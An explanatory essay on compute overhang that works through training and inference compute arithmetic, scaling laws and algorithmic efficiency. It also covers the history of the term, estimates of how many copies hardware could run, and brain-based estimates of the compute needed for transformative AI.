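# Compute overhang and sudden algorithmic breakthroughs in AI

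## Training compute, algorithmic efficiency and the argument in outline

A compute overhang occurs when existing computer hardware would be enough for far more capable artificial intelligence (AI) if researchers found better algorithms. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term more narrowly, as a situation in which enough hardware already exists to run many powerful AI systems as soon as the first one is developed.

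The subject matters because people treat compute, the computing power that goes into AI, as a guide to what AI will be able to do. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a research group's running list of AI trends, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Forecasters extend such trends to estimate when AI will reach a given level, and lawmakers have imposed legal duties based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Both practices are less reliable than they look if a new idea, rather than another generation of data centres, could bring transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution.

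Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that an avalanche of fundamental advances in the main stage of training could come as soon as 2027. He reasoned that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, and that AI systems could now find them in quick succession, much as OpenAI's models had begun solving open problems in mathematics. This is a forecast, though from someone with unusually good data. OpenAI attributes its steep gains in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in both research and compute, so they are not clear evidence of progress from ideas alone.

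### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second.

A modern AI model is a neural network, essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers using a huge body of examples, and inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) worked out how much computation each takes for a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Processing one token (a word or a piece of one) takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, because the computer must also calculate how to change each parameter, which takes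 about twice as much computation as the processing. A model with N parameters trained on D tokens therefore needs about 6 × N × D FLOP.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP. Generating a 1,000-token answer with the finished model takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, some fifty billion times less. Training uses only three times as much compute per token, so nearly all of the gap comes from the number of tokens. This is why Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the hardware needed to train a leading model at 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips that do most AI computation) but the hardware needed to run it at only a few.

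To convert a training run's total FLOP into chip time, Epoch AI divides the total by the chip's peak speed and by the share of that peak the chip achieves in practice, which it assumes to be 15 to 35 percent in the main stage of training. For the H800, an Nvidia chip with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, and a share of 25 percent, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 11 million chip-hours, or about 47 days on 10,000 chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 100,000 of these chips for the same time.

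Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took between 1 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, similar to OpenAI's GPT-4. The first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. It puts Grok-3's successor, Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Most of these figures are outside estimates, and some are rough. The plausible range for Claude Opus 4, for example, is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

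In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of examples. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model. One of its main methods is reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, such as a correct proof or a program that passes its tests. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki describes pretraining as the source of a model's latent abilities and later techniques as ways of drawing them out.

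In at least one well-documented case, reinforcement learning used less compute than pretraining. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, it took 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75 percent of the pretraining compute, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). That share will probably rise. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted one set of equations to both stages and found that the best share for reinforcement learning increases with the total compute budget. As it does, counts of training compute that leave out reinforcement learning will miss more of the total.

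### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is an equation that relates the resources in a training run to the performance of the model that comes out. The usual measure of performance is pretraining loss, the model's error in predicting text it has not seen; log-perplexity is another name for the same quantity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form, written here with k for the constant:

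L(C) = L∞ + k × C^(−α)

As training compute C grows, the loss L falls toward a floor L∞ along a power law, and the exponent α sets how quickly it falls. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law without the floor to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found α to be about 0.05 when they divided the compute well between model size and data. With that exponent, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent.

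Small differences in loss, such as this 11 percent, can go with large differences in ability. On OpenAI's main evaluation dataset, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason productively through a problem in steps. Below 0.8, OpenAI has seen what it calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. The law predicts only a model's loss, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted these abilities from the numbers beforehand.

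A scaling law also holds only for a particular network design, kind of data and training method. Changing any of these may shift the curve or alter its slope, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. For reinforcement learning, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that reward rises with compute and then levels off, at different heights for different methods. A method that looks better with little compute can therefore turn out worse with a lot.

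Loss is also an incomplete measure because it misses gains made after pretraining. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's published losses hardly differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Nearly all of the company's progress over that period must have come from post-training and from models that reason at length before they answer. The scaling hypothesis, the claim that applying more compute and data to known general methods is enough to reach very capable AI, therefore needs more support than a falling pretraining loss.

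### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

A better recipe reaches the same result with less compute. Algorithmic efficiency, A, measures how much less:

A = (compute the older method needs) ÷ (compute the newer method needs)

with both methods reaching the same performance. Effective compute, E, is then the physical compute of a training run multiplied by that factor:

E = A × C

Suppose the older method needs 10^26 FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 10^25. Then A is 10, and on the hardware figures above, 10,000 chips can do in 47 days what previously took 100,000. If the tenfold advantage holds at larger scale, a company that already owns 100,000 chips can make its next run equivalent to 10^27 FLOP with the old method, without adding any chips. Physical training compute, growing fivefold a year, would take about seventeen months to deliver the same tenfold gain.

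In the scaling law, the new method replaces C with A × C, which shifts the curve towards smaller budgets without changing its shape. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) similarly note in *From AGI to ASI* that a fixed stock of hardware with improving algorithms is comparable to a larger stock with unchanged algorithms. They multiply three yearly growth factors, 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, and round the product down to a tenfold rise in effective compute each year. The factor for algorithms is the least certain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year, while the estimates Barnett collects range from 3 to 60.

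The idea of effective compute goes back at least to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which discusses how much less compute it took to train the models of 2018 than it would have taken to scale up the methods of 2012 to the same capabilities. Because the second amount is hypothetical, effective compute is harder to determine than a count of operations. Somebody has to choose the performance level at which to compare the two methods, and a different choice can give a different A. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a study of compute in AI regulation, accordingly describes effective compute as a relative metric that is harder to measure than training compute.

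A can also change with the size of the run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers: a network design that reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP might reduce it by a factor of 4 at 10^25. Such an innovation changes the slope of the curve as well as its position, so a single figure for the efficiency gain means little unless the scale is given.

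The formula also rests on an assumption, which a report on AI takeoff speeds from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, states explicitly. The formula treats every algorithmic advance as a multiplier on compute, so that one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. This assumes that the ideas of 2020 could have produced the same performance with enough compute. That seems reasonable for refinements of current methods, but it may fail for a wholly new kind of algorithm. If the old method could not reach the new performance with any amount of compute, the ratio of compute needed by the old and new methods has no finite value, and effective compute no longer usefully describes the change.

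### The argument

The case that an overhang undermines reliance on compute has four premises.

1. Some algorithm that researchers could find would give transformative AI on hardware that already exists.
2. That algorithm could arrive suddenly.
3. Finding and applying it would not take more compute than is at hand.
4. Limits tied to compute would then fail to bind in time.

The conclusion is that restrictions on compute offer less protection, and trends in compute less foresight, than they seem to.

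The claim that existing hardware is enough for transformative AI can be written as an inequality. C is the compute of the largest training run that today's chips could support, A is an algorithm's efficiency multiplier, and E* is the effective compute that transformative AI requires. The claim holds if somebody can find an algorithm for which A × C is at least E*. Nobody knows E*, and the inequality may be the wrong test if the algorithm belongs to a new paradigm.

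A sudden advance, or jump, delivers several years of progress at the earlier rate all at once. The faster algorithms were already improving, the larger an advance must be to count as a jump. If they normally improve threefold a year, the tenfold gain in the example is worth about two years of progress, and a four-year jump would require a gain of about eightyfold.

The compute premise covers both the experiments that lead to the algorithm and the final training run that uses it. The experiments can require a lot of compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that the big AI companies put a lot of compute into trying out training recipes. Whether enough compute is "at hand" also depends on who is searching, since a search that a company with 100,000 chips can run may be far beyond a university laboratory.

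Limits on compute come in two main forms. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, and a compute cap is an amount that a training run or a cluster of chips may not exceed. Suppose a law sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP because models trained with that much compute worry the legislature. After the tenfold improvement, a developer can build an equally capable model with 10^25 FLOP and have no duties under the law. The legislature can lower the threshold, so the premise depends on whether it does so in time. Barnett adds that as compute requirements fall, training can move to clusters small enough to escape monitoring, a problem that lowering the threshold does not solve by itself.

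Each premise can be false even if the others are true. The best algorithm within reach may need more hardware than exists. Or it may be good enough but arrive through a long series of small gains, which would give regulators time to lower their limits and forecasters time to correct their curves. A sudden advance may be possible in principle but require more experiments than anyone can run. And even if a sudden advance needs little compute, some limits may still work if governments react quickly or if the new systems need large numbers of chips to have much effect on the world. In that last case, only half of the conclusion would fail, because restrictions would still protect people but a forecaster who had watched only compute would have missed the advance.

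## What a compute overhang is

In the early 2010s, "overhang" described a situation in which computers were already fast enough to run an AI but researchers had not yet found the right program. Writers now also apply the term to the compute that a training run needs, and some apply it to the room for growth that builds up while developers hold back. The argument about sudden algorithmic breakthroughs does not depend on all three meanings.

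### Origins of the term

The conference paper *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) discusses a forecast by several AI researchers that processing power beyond that of the human brain would become cheap within a few decades. The researchers thought the software for human-level AI would probably follow within two more decades, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), a blog post about the same work, notes that critics usually dispute the step from hardware to software, and considers what happens if they are right.

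If the software for human-level AI is easy to develop, the first such AI arrives as soon as a project can afford a computer big enough to run it. That computer is close to the limit of what anybody can buy, so there is little spare capacity for more copies, and later growth depends on better hardware. If the software is hard to develop, hardware keeps improving long after it can run a human-level AI. Whoever finds the missing insight can then run many copies at once, or a faster or larger version. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang" and concluded that AI would arrive gradually if it came early and abruptly if it came late.

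He thought the software bottleneck was plausible. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. His explanation was that insights are rare and come in sequence, since researchers cannot design the next experiment until they have the results of the last. Ten thousand people working for one year would probably not achieve more than a thousand working for ten.

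The idea spread quickly. *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes a version in which the surplus grows every year that the algorithm remains undiscovered, because Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) continues. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote of a "computing overhang" in 2012. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) used the same phrase and suggested that AIs copied across the world's hardware could quickly outnumber people and might think thousands or millions of times faster.

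Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made spare hardware part of a model of how fast AI would improve after reaching human level. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives the model as an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Hardware is one area where Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low, because a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines.

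A good objection in the discussion under the guide is that if hardware is cheap and useful, and can partly make up for poor software, a project would already be using a lot of it before its system reached human level. One participant answered that the right algorithm might not work at all until the last piece is in place, so earlier systems could not use the extra machines. But the same participant pointed out that the sudden change then comes from the algorithm, and somebody still has to explain why the algorithm would behave like that. The present argument therefore needs separate evidence that the algorithm could arrive suddenly, because spare hardware can make the effect of a jump larger but gives no reason to expect one.

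AI Impacts published its definition in July 2018 and kept the original sense of spare hardware for running AI systems. It also described the opposite case, where the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, so the first powerful systems would remain rare.

### Training, run-time and pause overhang

The early accounts compared the world's hardware with the amount needed to run an AI. Training a modern system takes far more compute than running one copy, so it helps to ask separately whether there is enough hardware to train a powerful system and how many copies of it the hardware could run afterwards.

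A training overhang exists when there is more hardware available than would be needed to train transformative AI with the best algorithm that could be found. A comment under *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a forum post about confusion over the term, defines it similarly for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities. By this definition, there is an overhang to the degree that somebody could invent an algorithm that leads to AGI before developers have scaled their training runs to the largest size they could reach within a short time.

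The commenter sees two ways this could already be the case. Current methods, with some obvious adjustments, might be enough at a scale that takes less effort than the Manhattan Project. Or current methods might fall short, but important insights might be within reach, and finding them would put developers in the same position. Only the second case involves a breakthrough. In the first, the advance comes from larger training runs, so a forecaster who tracks compute has at least a chance of predicting it.

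A run-time overhang exists when the available hardware could run very many copies of a powerful system as soon as one exists. AI Impacts describes this situation, which can occur without any surprise in algorithms. Suppose that training the first transformative system by ordinary methods takes several months on the largest cluster ever built. There is no training overhang, because developers had to build new hardware first. But when training ends, the whole cluster is free to run copies. This weakens half of Sandberg's 2010 conclusion. He expected little spare capacity if AI arrived at the limit of what researchers could afford, but if training sets that limit, the spare capacity appears anyway.

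The reverse is also possible. A new kind of system might take little compute to train but so much to run that each copy occupies a large part of a data centre. Existing hardware would then be enough to create the system but not to run many copies of it.

A pause overhang is unused room for larger training runs that builds up while companies or governments hold AI development back. *Taboo "compute overhang"* favours a similar definition, in which an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. Using up such an overhang requires money, chips and known methods, but no new ideas.

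The argument about sudden algorithms depends mainly on a training overhang. One of its premises is that such an overhang exists, meaning that some findable algorithm would give transformative AI on existing hardware. Its premise about the compute at hand also counts the compute needed for the experiments that lead to the algorithm. A run-time overhang makes it more likely that limits on compute would fail to take effect in time, because a government has less time to react if developers can run a hundred thousand copies of a trained system within days. The argument does not need a pause overhang, although a pause could let developers attempt a larger training run.

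Whether short timelines mean more or less overhang depends on which definition is used, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about the answer. If transformative AI arrives soon, the run-time overhang will tend to be smaller because hardware has had less time to accumulate. But under the forum definition, an early arrival counts as an overhang if developers have not yet scaled up as far as they could.

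### How many copies the hardware could run

The size of a run-time overhang follows from the figures for training and inference. Take a training run of 10^26 FLOP that lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The cluster must sustain

10^26 ÷ (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP per second

Suppose the finished model has 10^12 active parameters, the ones it uses for each token. (Many current models use only some of their parameters at a time.) At 2 FLOP per parameter, each token takes 2 × 10^12 FLOP, so a copy that writes 50 tokens a second needs 10^14 FLOP per second. Dividing the cluster's speed by this figure gives about 116,000 copies running at the same time.

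The model's size hardly matters to this result. Training takes 6 × N × D FLOP, for N parameters and D tokens, so a run that lasts t seconds needs a cluster with a speed of 6 × N × D ÷ t. A copy that writes s tokens a second needs 2 × N × s. When one divides the first expression by the second, N cancels:

number of copies = 3 × D ÷ (s × t)

In the example, D is about 17 trillion tokens. The cluster processes almost 2 million tokens per second during training, and it could process about three times as many if it only had to run the model. One copy writes 50 tokens per second. The number of copies is so large because the model is trained on so much text.

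Suppose a new algorithm lets a model of the same size learn as much from a hundredth of the text. A cluster one hundredth as large could then train it in the same 100 days, but could run only about 1,160 copies. The other 99 percent of the original hardware can run copies too. An estimate of the run-time overhang after such a breakthrough has to include all the hardware that people could switch to the new system, because the training cluster may be a small part of the total.

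The calculation leaves out several things that would lower the number of copies, including memory. At one byte per parameter, 10^12 parameters fill a terabyte, while the H100, an Nvidia chip with the same peak speed as the H800, holds 80 gigabytes. Storing the model therefore takes 13 H100s, and more if it has many inactive parameters. At 25 percent of peak speed, the cluster in the example consists of about 46,000 H100s, enough for some 3,600 sets of the parameters, so each set would have to serve about 33 copies at once. This is possible because copies can share the parameters, but each copy also needs its own memory for the text it is working on. Long documents or tasks fill up that memory, so fewer copies fit. The model also has to relate each new token to everything before it, which adds computation that the figure of 2 FLOP per parameter does not include.

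Chips also tend to achieve a smaller share of their peak speed when a model generates text than when it trains, because they then spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. If the share dropped from 25 to 5 percent, the cluster could run about 23,000 copies. Each copy also gets less done if it generates reasoning tokens, the working it writes out before it answers. A copy that writes ten reasoning tokens for every answer token produces fewer than five answer tokens a second.

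Better hardware and software for inference raise the number. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Much of the growth in agent capacity would not show up in a count of FLOP alone.

Published estimates are higher than the example, mostly because they assume more hardware. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, which he says matches the clusters that developers should have by about 2027. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's mid-2026 figures had the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. On the assumptions above, it could run about 1.75 million copies, which is consistent with his estimate.

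Holden Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined* estimates that the compute used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. At 10^14 FLOP per second for each copy, 300 million copies would use about 10^30 FLOP in a year. That is ten thousand times the training run in the example, so his estimate applies only if human-level AI takes far more compute to train. Muehlhauser and Bostrom suggest that AIs could quickly outnumber people. Eight billion copies would require more than three billion H100s, far more than now exist, unless each copy needed much less compute than the model in the example. Even a hundred thousand copies of a capable researcher, working without rest, would be a large research workforce.

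### Whether the term means anything without an algorithm

*Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that some of the author's friends gave different definitions of "hardware overhang" when asked. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post argues that this concept is not useful, because with arbitrarily good methods people could train human-level AI on very little hardware. By that definition, there has probably been an overhang for a long time, so knowing that one exists doesn't help anyone predict the next few years. A claim about hardware is informative only if it also specifies a level of algorithmic progress. The post therefore advises people to avoid the term or define it each time.

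Other writers have added to the confusion by using "algorithmic overhang" for the same situation, in which hardware is ahead of algorithms. The first word in "hardware overhang" names what there is too much of, so a reader could just as well take "algorithmic overhang" to mean good algorithms that are waiting for hardware.

The objection is sound against the bare claim that existing hardware is enough, but a more careful definition avoids this problem. One commenter proposes defining an overhang as the possibility that AGI is one or a few easy-to-find insights away and would need much less compute than the largest runs so far. This definition counts only algorithms that researchers have a realistic chance of finding. In the notation of the previous section, the size of a training overhang is then the probability that researchers will find, within a stated number of years, an algorithm for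 which A × C is at least E*.

Whether there is an overhang depends heavily on the time horizon, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose transformative AI would take 10^29 FLOP with today's methods and the largest run today's hardware allows is 10^27 FLOP. Researchers then need a hundredfold gain in efficiency. If algorithms improve threefold a year, that takes a little over four years, so there is probably an overhang on a five-year horizon even without a sudden breakthrough. On a one-year horizon, there is an overhang only to the extent that researchers might make four years of progress in one. For short horizons, then, whether existing hardware is enough depends on whether progress comes in jumps.

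The commenter concedes that this definition is fuzzy. Even somebody who knew every possible design for an AGI would not know how long researchers would take to think of the right one. The probability is therefore hard to estimate, as it is for most questions about future technology. Someone who claims there is an overhang can still specify the capability, the number of years and the hardware.

### Which hardware counts

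The definition of C needs a maximum length for the training run, such as the 100 days in the example, because any cluster can complete any run if it has unlimited time. A single H100 running at 25 percent of its peak would reach 10^26 FLOP after more than 12,000 years. The definition also needs to state whose hardware is counted. *Taboo “compute overhang”* argues that what matters for forecasts and decisions is how much hardware a laboratory uses and how much it could use if it wanted, rather than the global supply.

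According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, much of the world's AI compute lies outside the top laboratories. Likely users include smaller developers of language models, services that run models with freely available weights, and people who build systems for biology, robotics, image generation and product recommendations. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, by Epoch AI's count, the chipmaker Broadcom shipped enough of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, to match the computing power of 2 million H100s, nearly three times that of the data centre with 700,000.

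Most of these chips are already in use, but they can still count toward an overhang. AI Impacts' definition includes hardware that people can divert to powerful AI systems, and a company that uses its chips to rank videos might rent them out for a high enough price. The amount of available hardware therefore depends partly on how much a breakthrough is worth to the people who want to use it.

Idle chips that nobody can assemble into one cluster are harder to classify. Training usually requires chips to exchange updates constantly over fast connections, so a million chips spread over thousands of sites cannot replace a million in one place. Scattered chips should count towards a training overhang only if the new algorithm can train over slow connections or needs so little compute that one site is enough. Even if they don't count, they can make up a large run-time overhang once somebody has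 trained the system elsewhere and sent out its parameters, because each copy needs only a small group of chips and the groups do not have to communicate with one another.

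## Whether existing hardware could be enough

The best evidence that existing hardware could be enough for transformative AI is the human brain. It runs on about 20 watts and learns from far less text than a large language model, yet people with ordinary brains invented farming, science and computers. A fairly small learning system with the required abilities is therefore possible. Whether today's chips could match it depends on how much computation the brain's work requires, and on whether anyone can find an algorithm that does the same work with about as little computation.

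### How much the brain computes

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated what computer speed would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He did the work for Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. His main method counts the signals that pass between brain cells. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, sets out the numbers in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between cells. Each carries 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and modelling a signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP. The two ends of the range are then

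10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP per second

10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP per second

Carlsmith compared this range with estimates from other methods. One method takes the compute needed to match a part of the brain that AI can already imitate, such as the visual cortex, and scales it up to the whole brain. Another uses the brain's energy supply and Landauer's principle, which sets the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. The brain is probably far from this limit, because it uses much of its energy to move signals around.

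Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 is below 10 percent. Neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and he warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards lower figures. He estimated a sufficient speed rather than the minimum, so an efficient program might need less.

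Byrnes revises the range downwards. He prefers estimates of 10^14 synapses and 0.1 signals per second for each, and he allows 1 FLOP per signal, which gives 10^13 FLOP per second. He would then cut this by perhaps another factor of 100, because a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm could write it directly for a chip without simulating any cells. Similarly, simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator is a very slow way to multiply two numbers. He doesn't justify the size of this last cut, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because he treats 10^14 FLOP per second as a cautious upper limit.

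Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were much less optimistic. In early 2023, their median estimate of the compute needed to run a human-level AI, five years after the first one appears, was 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second. Byrnes suspects they assumed no important algorithmic improvements along the way.

### A lifetime of learning

These speeds are for running a brain-like system. To estimate the cost of training one, multiply the speed by the time a person takes to grow up and learn a profession. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, did this in her 2020 forecast of when developers could afford to train transformative AI. She called the result the lifetime anchor. With 10^15 FLOP per second and 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, it comes to

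10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

This is about a hundredth of a 10^26 FLOP training run, and a five-hundredth of the run that produced Grok 4. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed speed of the brain, as the table shows. The last column gives the number of H100 chips needed to do the computation in 100 days at 25 percent of their peak speed.

| Speed of the brain (FLOP per second) | Total over 10^9 seconds (FLOP) | H100s needed for 100 days |
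|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (bottom of Carlsmith's range) | 10^22 | 5 |
| 10^14 (Byrnes's upper limit) | 10^23 | 46 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith's central figure) | 10^24 | 460 |
| 10^17 (top of Carlsmith's range) | 10^26 | 46,000 |
| 10^21 (less than 10 percent likely to fall short) | 10^30 | 460 million |

A small company could pay for any of the first three rows. A commenter on Byrnes's later essay *Foom & Doom 1* estimated a human lifetime of computation at roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which then cost about $200,000 to rent, and expected the price to fall to about $30,000 in five years.

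Developers passed 10^24 FLOP years ago and did not get transformative AI at that scale, so the lifetime anchor underestimated the training compute that current methods need. It could still be accurate for a better algorithm, and whether there is a training overhang depends on how much compute such an algorithm would need.

### How much text a person needs

People also learn from much less data than AI models do, a comparison the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens or hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens gets about 100,000 times as much text as the person. Practical skills show a similar gap. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that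 self-driving cars are trained on a thousand to ten thousand times as much data as the teenager gets, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience.

People also learn from what they see and touch, and Patel thinks counting this would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. That would remove much of the gap, but he doubts that people's intelligence comes from this sensory data. Blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and deaf people who rely on sign language and reading take in fewer than 200 million words.

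Larger models need less data to reach the same performance, so one might hope that a model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would learn like a person. The published scaling laws do not support this. In the 2022 law known as Chinchilla, the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens is

L = L∞ + a ÷ N^0.34 + b ÷ D^0.28

where a and b are constants. When a developer divides a fixed amount of compute in the best way between model size and data, the second term is about 0.82 times the third. Making the model infinitely large removes the second term, so the third can grow to 1.82 times its earlier size without raising the loss. The amount of data then falls by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 9. Since people seem to be thousands of times more efficient than current models, Patel concludes that they are on a different scaling curve altogether. The law comes from experiments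 with much smaller models, but it would have to be badly wrong to close a gap of that size.

An algorithm that learned from less data would not necessarily need less hardware. On Carlsmith's central figure, the brain performs 10^24 FLOP while a person encounters 200 million words, or 5 × 10^15 FLOP per word. Training a language model with 10^12 active parameters takes 6 × 10^12 FLOP per token, about 800 times less. If that figure is right, the brain can learn from little text partly because it does far more computation per word, although much of that computation goes into seeing and moving. Its total is still only a hundredth of a 10^26 FLOP training run because it uses so much less text. A new algorithm that matched the brain's data efficiency but went over each example many thousands of times could need as much hardware as today's methods.

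### Byrnes's case for a single gaming card

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"*, goes much further than the lifetime sum. He thinks that something like one consumer gaming GPU will be enough to train human-level AI from scratch and to run it at human speed, and that training will take a thousandth of the compute developers were using for language models in 2022.

Byrnes's argument begins with the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units, that starts with random settings and has to learn nearly everything. The design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome. It also has to be very general, because people use it to found companies and fly rockets, which evolution never selected for. He infers that there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence"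 that language models lack, and that developers compensate with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

The hardware figure comes from his earlier work. An Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a peak speed of 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP per second, close to his upper limit for the brain. He gave a 75 percent chance that a gaming computer with this card could run an AI with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann, once people had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient.

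Memory could be a tighter limit than speed. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of useful information. He reasoned that about a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge a language model has, and that this knowledge would compress to around 10^10 bits. The card can read 10 gigabytes from its memory 100 times a second, which he thought was probably fast enough. In 2024 he raised his upper estimate to 100 gigabytes after a reader pointed to people such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. An AI that needed all 100 gigabytes would not fit in the card's memory, but Byrnes kept his 75 percent estimate.

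Byrnes also makes a bolder claim about training AI than about running it. Raising a child to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation the engineer's brain performs in one year of work. Holden Karnofsky had suggested that the ratio for AI might be several hundred million. Byrnes has no firm explanation for the difference, but if the human ratio applies, a machine that can run the AI can also train it in a reasonable time.

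Training time still matters, because a 20-year training run would be impractical. Byrnes expects training to take perhaps a couple of weeks. In two weeks an RTX 4090 performs at most 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the lifetime total for a brain that runs at 10^14 FLOP per second. Either the algorithm must learn with much less computation than the brain uses, or the developer must spread the work over about a thousand cards, which Byrnes expects to be easy. Jacob Cannell, another writer on brain-inspired AI, also estimated that training would need about a thousand GPUs, though he based this on memory. A university department could obtain a thousand cards, so premise 1 would hold on either figure.

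The argument's weak point is its claim that language models lack something the cortex has. One commenter under the essay cites Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning and thinks current models already capture much of how the cortex works. The same commenter notes that several network designs now match the transformer and none clearly beats it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another replies that all of these designs may share a limitation of the general approach. Byrnes also believes that language models will never run a large company on their own. He mostly leaves this prediction undefended, and it has become harder to defend as AI agents take on longer tasks. But the lifetime calculation does not depend on it, because a method that needs less compute could exist even if language models reached transformative AI by brute force.

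### What the brain comparison leaves out

A common objection is that evolution has already done the equivalent of pretraining, so the computation of one lifetime is only the last stage of training. Patel answers that evolution could pass on a design for learning but hardly the learned parameters themselves, because the genome is too small. It holds at most about 3 gigabytes, only 1 to 2 percent of which codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model fill terabytes. He adds that even a fully pretrained model needs far more examples than an educated adult to learn a new skill, such as another programming language.

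The reply is convincing about stored knowledge. But AI researchers lack the design, which evolution found by testing variants on vast numbers of animals over hundreds of millions of years. The lifetime anchor leaves out the compute needed for that search. Byrnes thinks a small team could work out the important settings by trial and error. If he is wrong, the final training run might need little compute while the experiments leading to it need a lot, and the problem would then be with premise 3.

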